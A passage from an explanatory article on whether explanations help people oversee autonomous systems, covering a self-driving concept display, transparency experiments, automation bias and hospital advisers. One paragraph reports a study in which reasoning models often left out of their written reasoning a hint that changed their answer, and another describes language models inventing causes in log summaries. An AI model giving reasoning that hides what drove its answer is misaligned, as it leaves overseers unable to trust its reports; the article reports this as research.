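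Kenny and colleagues call the result a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The driver sees the concepts as percentages beside a map of detected objects and the planned path. The concept values are the scoring layer's only input, so they determine which path the system chooses, and Kenny and colleagues therefore call the explanations "causally faithful". They contrast this with post hoc methods, which add an explanation to a finished model without guaranteeing that it reflects what caused the decision.

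On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the cause. The display showed that the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with a similar pattern in its speed and in that value.

The driver's explanation therefore failed the test. Removing the cone did not test the system's explanation in the same way. A direct test would be to hold the concept's value down in the software and see whether the car drove on. The system's explanation is supported mainly by the design and by the other drives, in which the car tended to slow down when this concept rose above 50%. The display also does not show what at that spot resembled a stopped vehicle. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) acknowledged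 in an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, that CW-Net can show that a scene is similar to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why it classes them as similar. An engineer who wants to fix the false stop still has to find the reason.

In another case, the car stopped unexpectedly just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the value fell and the car set off again. This is weaker evidence than the cone example, because moving the car changed its position relative to everything around it, not only the parked cars. The researchers also used a different version of the software, in which the classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer instead of feeding a new one. The planner did not use the concepts in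 that version, and Kenny and colleagues accept that its explanations may be less faithful.

The third case involved a cyclist, and the car stopped safely every time. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the safety driver assumed the car had stopped because it had detected the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver became more cautious and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the car's sensors had picked up the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists, and it chose paths that would have caused a collision. A separate emergency brake had stopped the car.

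CW-Net covers only the planner, so no concept on the display could have identified the brake as the cause. The driver realised something was wrong because a number did not rise. An operator with no reason to watch that number could easily have missed this. Luckcuck and colleagues had foreseen the general problem that a system's behaviour is hard to account for when part of the system works separately from the components that decide and explain.

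The concept names also need caution. When the classifier reported that a concept applied, it was right only 23% of the time, averaged over the concepts. Kenny and colleagues reply that a badly recognised concept can be informative, because it may show what the planner has failed to learn, as with the cyclist. That is a good answer for an engineer, but a driver might read "close to another vehicle" as a fact about the road. Ten concepts such as "slow" and "at an intersection" also seem too few to rank 146 paths, yet the car drove much as before. The values probably carry more information than their names suggest, in which case the display shows the correct values under names that only partly describe them.

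Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the three events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. After seeing the concepts, eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 improved their judgement of why the car had acted, by changing to the right reason or adjusting their confidence in the right direction. The task was fairly easy, because they were choosing between two reasons and the display favoured one of them. A further study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where the safety driver drove by hand while CW-Net ran in the background. Of the 100 people in this study, those who saw the concepts understood surprising events better and predicted the car's behaviour more accurately than those who saw only data on its motion. The two groups did not differ reliably on unsurprising events. Nobody in either study had to take over a moving car.

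All the tests used one prototype. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the project, Tomov (2026) describes the prototype as an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. A better planner would have fewer gaps for the display to reveal, and its remaining failures might fall outside any list of ten concepts.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a robot's log into a paragraph or write out reasons for its own recommendation. Both read well, but Tomov warns that explanations in natural language, though understandable, may not be accurate. Inaccuracies can arise because a language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, even when it is explaining causes, and no part of that process checks the explanation against the computation that led to the decision.

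In a hypothetical example, a passport gate compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph. The log shows a match score of 0.61, a required score of 0.70 and a referral to an officer. A language model summarises this as "The gate referred the traveller because poor lighting lowered her match score." The log contains no information about lighting. The model added it because poor lighting is a common explanation for low scores. A programmer can catch this kind of error by requiring every statement to cite a log entry.

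A false link between two real entries is harder to catch. Suppose the log also shows that a second person stepped into the gate three seconds before the referral. The summary might give that as the reason, and it could cite a real log entry for each event. Only the faithfulness test can show whether the reason is true. Engineers replay the case once with the second person deleted and once with the score raised to 0.75. If the gate's software still refers the traveller in the first replay but lets her through in the second, the score was the reason.

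When a language model makes the recommendation itself, there may be no separate log of causes to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input while generating the rest, but it can also omit what mattered most. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested for such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but a hospital could use the same method before buying a system. It could add a note with a colleague's opinion to a set of patient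 records, find the cases where the note changes the recommendation, and count how often the written reasons mention it.

It is safer to use a language model only to phrase reasons that other software has established. For the fire service's drone, ordinary code can look up the rule that made it return and the reading that triggered the rule, and the language model can put them into a sentence. That sentence still needs checking, because the model can easily change "The sensor on the rear left motor read 92 °C" to "the rear left motor overheated". If the sensor was faulty, a mechanic who reads the second version may replace a working motor and leave the faulty sensor in place.

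## Do operators oversee a system better when they can see its reasoning?

Operators usually understand a system better when its display shows its reasoning, and they accept more of its good advice. The evidence that they catch more of its mistakes is weaker and more mixed. Even a faithful explanation helps operators catch mistakes only if they compare it with the facts and notice what is wrong.

Researchers test this by giving people the same task and varying how much of the system's reasoning the screen shows. Much of this work is military, and many of the participants are students.

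### Two hundred missions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 undergraduates to choose vehicles for 200 simulated missions. In each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to pick the better of two crewless vehicles for reaching a search area. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weights of these measures varied between missions (80%, 10% and 10%, for example), and route conditions such as rain could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender used this information to propose one vehicle as Plan A. The student accepted Plan A or chose the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learned which was right.

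The Recommender was right in 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a condition, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both. Every student completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The plainer display showed how much importance the Recommender gave to each measure. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure, and included a bar chart of the conditions it had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If it had overlooked rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so a student who compared the two could find the mistake. In a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, the Recommender made a mistake that did not change its choice, so students who rejected every plan containing an error would have rejected some correct ones.

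With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported slightly less workload. They were no more likely to reject wrong advice, although the evidence against it was on the screen.

Tatasciore and colleagues also report that the fuller display made students better at telling right advice from wrong. This seems to contradict the result for wrong advice, but it follows from the way they measured it. If *H* is the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, the measure is

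*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose someone accepts 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. Her *d*′ is 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78. With a better display she accepts 80% of right advice and still 40% of wrong advice, and her *d*′ rises to 1.09. This is a real improvement, because she wastes less good advice without following more bad advice. But she still follows four wrong recommendations in every ten, so a hospital that relies on her to stop errors is no safer.

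About half the students also saw how confident the Recommender was. They learned in training that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time. The two labels appeared equally often. Students who saw the labels clearly paid attention to them, but did no better overall than those who didn't see them.

| | Fuller display, compared with plainer | "Somewhat" confident, compared with "highly" |
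|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | More | Less |
| Wrong advice rejected | No difference | More |
| Telling right advice from wrong (*d*′) | Better | No difference |
| Time for a correct decision | Shorter | Longer |
| Reported workload | Lower | Higher |

The labels did not help because a student could not choose better by following them alone. In 100 missions, 50 recommendations are "highly confident", of which 45 are right, and 50 are "somewhat confident", of which 30 are right. A student who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would catch 20 of the 25 mistakes but also reject 30 right recommendations. That student would choose correctly in 65 missions, compared with 75 for a student who accepted everything. The lower label is useful only if it prompts the student to check the chart and tell the 20 wrong recommendations from the 30 right ones. Tatasciore and colleagues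 expected that it might, but students responded to the labels in much the same way whichever display they had.

Confidence information has worked better where low confidence meant that the advice was probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice in flight. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so refusing all of it was a good strategy. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias. A buyer should therefore ask how often a system is right when it reports low confidence. If it is right 60% of the time, staff need some way to check the advice, because they cannot decide whether to follow it from the warning alone.

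### When the reasoning gets checked

Other experiments with similar tasks have had conflicting results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. In one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), as described by Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting it. In another, by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), greater transparency helped when people knew the adviser was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people did not study the reasoning closely enough when they thought the adviser was good.

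*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) found a similar tendency in a different task. Participants used a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school because of snow. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast, which tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable. If this pattern holds elsewhere, visible reasoning will be least useful for catching errors in the most reliable systems, which are the ones organisations have most reason to buy.

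The effect also depends on whether the system gives a recommendation. In the experiments above, people saw the reasoning alongside advice, so it is hard to tell what effect the reasoning has alone. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separates the two. Participants again chose vehicles for missions, with no extra information, a medium amount or a large amount, and each person worked both with and without recommendations. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes inaccurate.

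Extra information led to better choices only when a recommendation came with it. However, recommendations made people worse at noticing when the system's information was inaccurate, apparently because they examined it less closely. A designer who removes the recommendation to make operators think for themselves may get closer attention to the data and worse decisions. More information also made people faster and raised their ratings of trust and usability, even though their choices did not improve without a recommendation. Favourable ratings from staff are therefore poor evidence that a display improves oversight. (Why people accept wrong advice in the first place is a separate question.)

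### The average effect

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments published since 2000 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were military, and none came from hospitals or border control. Greater transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to tasks in which people only monitored the system. Results also varied with how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

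Their review summarises the direction of the findings. A meta-analysis also estimates the size of an effect, usually in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of 81 studies in 2023. According to Short, whose thesis Wickens co-supervised, they found that transparency reduced errors by 0.99, raised trust by 0.81 and raised dependence on the automation by 0.45.

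The results for automation failures matter most for oversight. Transparency still reduced errors by 0.44 when the automation failed, compared with 1.02 in routine work. This is the best evidence that visible reasoning helps people cope with a faulty system. But dependence rose by 0.92 in failures and only 0.22 in routine work, which is worrying if it means that people relied more on the automation when they should have relied on it less. The averages don't show whether this happened, because the studies that measured errors may not be the ones that measured dependence.

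Rajabiyazdi (2023) is much less optimistic in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and sorted them by how much extra information the display showed. One of her analyses combined ten studies, and she states in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these do not show that transparency improves performance on average.

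Her own experiment also found no evidence that giving a rationale improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. In it, 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with help from a machine-learning program. The display explained each of the program's judgements with a chart of feature weights, decision rules or both.

### How the syntheses can disagree

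"We cannot conclude that it helps" is a weaker claim than "it does not help", and two analyses can find the same average effect and still reach different verdicts. Suppose the true effect of transparency varies between settings, with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation τ of 0.5, and each study estimates its own effect with a sampling variance *v* of 0.08. The average of *k* such studies has a standard error of

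SE = √((τ² + *v*) / *k*).

The 95% range for the average effect extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) on either side. A range for the effect in one new setting also has to allow for the variation between settings (τ²), so the analyst replaces SE with √(τ² + SE²). These invented figures give the following ranges.

| | 10 studies | 81 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 95% range for the average | −0.01 to 0.71 | 0.22 to 0.48 |
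| 95% range for a new setting | −0.69 to 1.39 | −0.64 to 1.34 |

With ten studies, the range for the average effect just includes zero, so the analyst cannot rule out that transparency has no effect, but with 81 the benefit is clear. But a fire service choosing a display for one control room needs the bottom row, which gives the range for a new setting. That range barely changes as studies accumulate, and on these figures performance would get worse in about a quarter of new settings. Rajabiyazdi also distinguishes the average effect from what would happen in a new system.

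Researchers also mean different things by transparency. According to Short, Sargent and colleagues define it to include an account of how the system works, a confidence rating or the raw data behind a prediction. But in Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), people shown a prediction with a confidence score can be in the comparison group that received no explanation. Such a screen could therefore count as transparent in one analysis and as unexplained in the other.

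Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 studies in which people classified cases with help from AI. People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people who worked unaided by 0.52 standard deviations. When both groups received AI advice, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.16. If accuracy typically varies between people by ten percentage points, the 0.09 is a gain of about one point.

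Even this gain may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. Explanations added 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those where he had some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no reliable difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result.

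Haag's 0.09 and the 0.99 of Sargent and colleagues measure different things. Haag included only tasks with a right or wrong answer and measured the share that people got right. He also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because learning from one could affect their results with another. That rule would exclude the 200-mission experiment, where everyone used both displays. A buyer of software that classifies scans or travellers should give more weight to Haag's figure, because the tasks he included are closer to that work and he checked the quality of the studies. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of hers.

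His measure still does not answer the main question about oversight, because accuracy could rise by one point while correct rejection falls, as in the earlier worked example. Short also cites several experiments in which people with an automated adviser did better than unaided people but no better than the adviser alone. If human supervision does not raise average accuracy, the argument for it depends largely on the unusual cases where the system makes a serious mistake, and average accuracy is a poor guide to those.

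### Navigators and nuclear crews

Experiments with professionals are rarer. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also offset the effect of heavy traffic on their understanding of the system's reasoning. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed the reasoning behind them, so van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is short.

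The navigators' task was to interpret the display, so the results concern their understanding of the system. Overseeing it also requires them to overrule a bad manoeuvre. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, calls transparency "an important prerequisite" for safe and effective supervision. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that navigators with enough time understand such a system better when they can see its reasoning.

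Another ship-simulator study, on which van de Merwe also worked, had less encouraging results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested several layers of information with nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, but the extra information did not improve every level of situation awareness. Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A passive navigator may understand the system's plan and still let it continue because nothing on the screen prompts her to question it.

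Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale plant simulator. The first two experiments used automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, interlocks and protective functions, and showing crews its activity appeared to improve their performance. In the third, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and a separate display showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not recur. Rajabiyazdi, who names Jamieson as one of her mentors, gives a starker account, saying that participants performed worst with more disclosure as the automation became more capable.

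The third experiment gave the automation more of the crew's work and also put the information about it in dedicated displays, and either change could explain the result. A controller that holds a valve at a set position has a simple job, and an operator can compare its state with the instruments around it. Software that carries out a procedure takes many steps in sequence, so the crew has to follow both the software and the plant. If the information is on a separate screen, the crew also has to look away from the plant to read it. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that results depended partly on how well the extra information fitted into the main display, which gives some support to the second explanation.

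A fire service drone that plans its own search and a hospital robot that chooses its own route are closer to the automation in the third experiment. A radiotherapy machine's automatic shutdown is closer to the automation in the first two. Evidence about one kind of automation is a poor guide to the other, even when the operators are equally skilled.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that their students probably differed from experts in skill and motivation, but point out that studies with experts have generally found benefits too. This agreement is more reassuring about operators' understanding than about their interventions, because the navigators were interpreting displays and the nuclear crews' benefit disappeared when the automation took over procedures.

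Expertise could change the results in either direction. An experienced nurse might notice that a program has ignored a patient's medication when a student would not. But after months of good advice from the program, she might also stop reading its reasons. The student experiments cannot show which tendency is stronger, because their participants had less than two hours' experience with the system.

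The students' work also differed from that of operators. The students had one task, with a new recommendation each time and nothing else to watch, while a drone pilot has to divide her attention between several machines, a radio and the fire, and often has to judge whether a decision is needed at all. The students also learned after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. A border officer who lets a traveller through on the system's recommendation may never find out whether it was right, and so has much less chance to learn when to distrust the system's reasoning.

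The systems in these experiments also make mistakes far more often than most systems an organisation would use. Tatasciore and colleagues chose an adviser that was wrong a quarter of the time, partly to collect enough data, and each student saw 50 wrong recommendations in an afternoon. If a hospital's program were wrong in one case out of 200 and a nurse handled 20 cases a day, she would see a wrong recommendation about once every ten working days, after some 200 explanations that gave her no reason to object. Van de Merwe and colleagues write in their review that as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene in time. Experiments with frequent mistakes may therefore overestimate how carefully the nurse would read explanations.

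## Why do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, and what prevents it?

The nurse in the last example had little reason to read explanations closely, because nearly all of them came with good advice. But people also accept wrong advice even when mistakes are common, when they can earn more by catching them, and when they find out after each case whether they were right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed this in an early study of 1,626 online workers.

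In one of the study's three tasks, people judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, helped by a program that was right 84% of the time. They learned the correct answer after judging each review. An extra bonus went only to people who got more than 90% right, so nobody could earn it by copying the program. People working alone were right 82% of the time, while those who saw the program's verdict and a confidence score were right 89% of the time. Another group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict, and were right 88% of the time. The highlights made people more likely to agree with the program whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

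Results were similar for logic questions from a law school admission test. With book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the program was wrong. Most people could spot the program's mistakes in the reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the program less after seeing such obvious errors.

### Why an explanation persuades

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the adviser's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can raise. Bansal and colleagues' participants described similar habits. In a sample of their accounts, 42% mentioned using the explanation, but only 5% mentioned using it to check the program's reasoning. Longer explanations also seem more plausible, according to Romeo and Conti's (2025) review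 of 35 experiments, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*.

Checking also takes effort, and the better the system, the less often a check finds a mistake. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to check an explanation, and a check always exposes a mistake. If the system is wrong in a quarter of cases, a person spends two minutes checking, on average, for each mistake she finds. The nurse's program is wrong in one case out of 200, so she spends 100 minutes. On most days she would miss no mistakes by skipping the checks.

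Complicated explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the three experiments in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, explanations helped people retrace a system's reasoning but also made their task more complex. Romeo and Conti report that people trust automation more than they should when its output is hard to verify. They also cite a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that easy-to-use explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard.

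Many explanations also give the operator nothing to check the advice against. For the law school questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same tone. Someone who cannot solve the question has no independent way to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds right. A heatmap on a medical image marks the areas that influenced a program's verdict, so it cannot show a tumour that the program missed. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists seem to have concentrated on the marked areas of mammograms and neglected the rest.

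An operator with relevant knowledge has more to check advice against. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that people need to see how a prediction arose before they can test it against their knowledge of the field. They found that explanations improved task performance. But having something to check against is not enough. In the 200-mission experiment, students could compare the Recommender's chart with the map, and they still rejected no more of its wrong advice.

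Romeo and Conti describe three studies, including one with 124 police officers, in which people mainly accepted advice that matched what they already believed, rather than showing a general tendency to follow the system. A display that makes people more sceptical of the system would not correct this, because they also need to question their own first impression.

### Finding out whether the advice was right

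People might learn when to trust an adviser if they regularly found out whether it had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in the 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave people 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each case). Only ten studies gave such feedback.

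Berger and colleagues compared how well a person and an AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*. A negative value means the pair did worse together than the better of the two did alone.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
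| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. The first result is the clearest. When people saw explanations but never learned the outcome, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. If accuracy varies between people by ten percentage points, −0.31 is a loss of about three points. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero, so it does not establish that people and AI did better together. There is stronger evidence that results with and without feedback differed when people saw explanations, as the data favoured models in which feedback mattered by about 21 to 1. Without explanations, the data did not support an effect of feedback.

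Feedback may teach people which explanations to believe. However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues' experiments, which are among the ten, used cases chosen so that people and the program were about equally accurate, which leaves more room for each to correct the other. The participants and the program did well as a team, but they did equally well without explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original meta-analysis's other study characteristics added, and the estimated effect of feedback had the same direction in all 12 versions. They still call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback.

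Ahn and colleagues (2024) studied interpretability and outcome feedback together, in an experiment that was not among the 74. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports that both had only modest effects on performance.

Outcome feedback also cannot reveal a faulty explanation when the advice itself is correct. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some correct advice came with an incorrect explanation. People picked up the faulty reasoning, and it hurt their performance both while they worked with the AI and afterwards. To prevent this, trainers have to go through the reasons as well as the answers.

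Feedback takes little of an operator's time, but the organisation must first know the outcomes. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a border agency may never learn whether a traveller's documents were genuine. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback. Hospitals and border agencies could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, including cases where the system was wrong. Feedback on a decision made in an emergency comes too late to change it, but a fire service could provide feedback in drills.

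### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think before they accepted advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredients correctly in 75% of meals. In the rest, it failed to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had identified, so participants could compare the list with the picture and notice what was missing.

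Two groups of displays gave the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one case with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three others, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, put something in the way:

- Participants made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
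- The advice appeared only when participants clicked a button.

The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

On questions where the AI was wrong, forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did much better. Across all questions, forcing designs and simpler displays gave equally good results, and both beat working without AI. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust least the designs that best helped them resist wrong advice.

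The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the results don't show that deciding first in particular caused the improvement. Each participant saw only three wrong suggestions with each design, too few to reveal small differences.

Later tests of having people decide before they see the AI's advice have had mixed results. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But in a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and trusted it too much when it agreed. Seeing the advice first improved doctors' accuracy overall, although it also made wrong advice more influential. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive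 capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that several researchers suspect some gains from deciding first come from people agreeing more with the AI, even when it is wrong, rather than from better thinking of their own.

Deciding before seeing the system's answer takes as long as working without the system, plus the time to compare the two answers. A clinic that bought software to read scans faster would lose most of that benefit, though it would gain a record of each reader's independent judgement. A fixed 30-second delay adds half an hour to a session of 60 scans. A button takes only a click, but staff can press it without thinking.

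None of these designs suits a drone pilot with two seconds to respond. An experiment by Cao and colleagues, also in Romeo and Conti's review, suggests that haste makes the problem worse. People who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's answer were more strongly influenced by it, and people who had more time to study the task beforehand trusted their own judgement more. In an emergency, operators have to do their independent thinking earlier. For example, a pilot can decide before take-off which windows matter most, then compare the software's search plan with that choice.

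Asking people to be careful is easier, but it may not help. In another vehicle-management experiment, Tatasciore and Loft (2025, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*) told people to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate, but this did not improve their use of the advice.

### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that systems give no recommendation, so that the operator has none to accept. In his design, called evaluative AI, the operator considers the possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each. Evidence against the option she favours may correct her own bias as well as the machine's.

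Bansal and colleagues tested a partial version that kept the recommendation. The display highlighted evidence for both verdicts when the program's confidence was low, and only for the program's choice otherwise. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 low-confidence cases included seven of the program's eight mistakes, so nearly every wrong verdict came with evidence against it. People agreed less often with low-confidence verdicts, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The program was right in the other 18 low-confidence cases, and people still had to tell these from the seven mistakes.

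The recommendation itself may also help people choose well. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, extra information improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation. This is a reason for caution about Miller's proposal, but the experiment did not test that proposal directly, because it did not set out evidence for and against each option.

Weighing evidence for several options takes longer than reading one verdict, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that removing the verdict may eliminate any gain in speed. Showing evidence without a verdict could suit a border officer deciding whether to refer a traveller for a second interview, or a medical team discussing a treatment. A fire commander with a minute to decide might have time for two options with one reason for each. A single clear instruction is safer for a pilot watching a drone approach a wall.

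### Warnings about where the system is weak

Warnings can also show operators in advance which cases deserve a check. Behzad and colleagues built such a warning for a program that predicted, with 80% accuracy, whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a small decision tree to predict the program's mistakes, then used the tree's branches to sort people into groups with similar characteristics. The display showed the program's accuracy for similar people alongside each prediction.

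They compared this with four other conditions in an experiment with 272 participants, who each judged 40 people and learned the right answer after each one. One group had no AI. The others saw the prediction alone, with a statement that the program was 80% accurate, or with the program's confidence in that prediction. Participants who received any information about the program's performance did better than those who received none. Both the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people helped them judge when to follow the program, and the accuracy for similar people appeared slightly more effective.

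The tree's predictions of whether the program would be right were correct only 66% of the time. Behzad and colleagues also chose the cases so that four of the program's eight mistakes came with a low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. A person who checked only the cases with a low figure would have missed half the mistakes.

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, studied people controlling a changing situation, a task closer to flying a drone than to judging incomes. As the title states, explaining the AI's weaknesses improved joint performance, though perhaps only because people accepted more good advice.

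There is some evidence that such warnings change what people do. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on choosing job candidates, summarised by Romeo and Conti, people who knew the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing people's responsibility for the outcome had no such effect.

Warnings are the easiest of these measures to use in an emergency, because operators can learn the main ones beforehand. A pilot who knows that her drone often misses people in smoke can immediately doubt a report that a smoky window is clear. But the order of training matters. According to Romeo and Conti, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. A fire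 service could mix successes and failures from the first drill, and include some failures that no warning covers.

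## What happened when hospital staff were given explanations?

Some autonomous systems in hospitals act on their own, while others only advise. A closed-loop insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and changes the pump's rate without asking anyone. The nurse typically sees the latest reading, its trend and the current rate. Closed-loop anaesthesia adjusts the flow of a drug based on signs of how deeply the patient is asleep. Some ventilators adapt their support to the patient's own breathing, and delivery robots choose their routes through the corridors. Staff have to step in if any of these systems takes the wrong action.

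Sepsis warning programs use a patient's record to calculate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and send an alert. Image-reading programs mark or name what they detect on a scan. Neither kind treats patients, so a wrong output does harm only if staff follow it or fail to look further. In all the experiments described here, the systems gave advice, although in one, doctors also said whether they would have stopped the system if it had been acting by itself.

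### An insulin adviser in Shanghai

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an insulin adviser that Zhongshan Hospital put into use in December 2022. The screen shows the patient's details, test results and blood glucose, along with the insulin and other medicines of the past three days. The doctor clicks on a window to see a recommended dose, can press a button marked "Expand explanation" to see the ten factors that mattered most, and then decides what dose to give.

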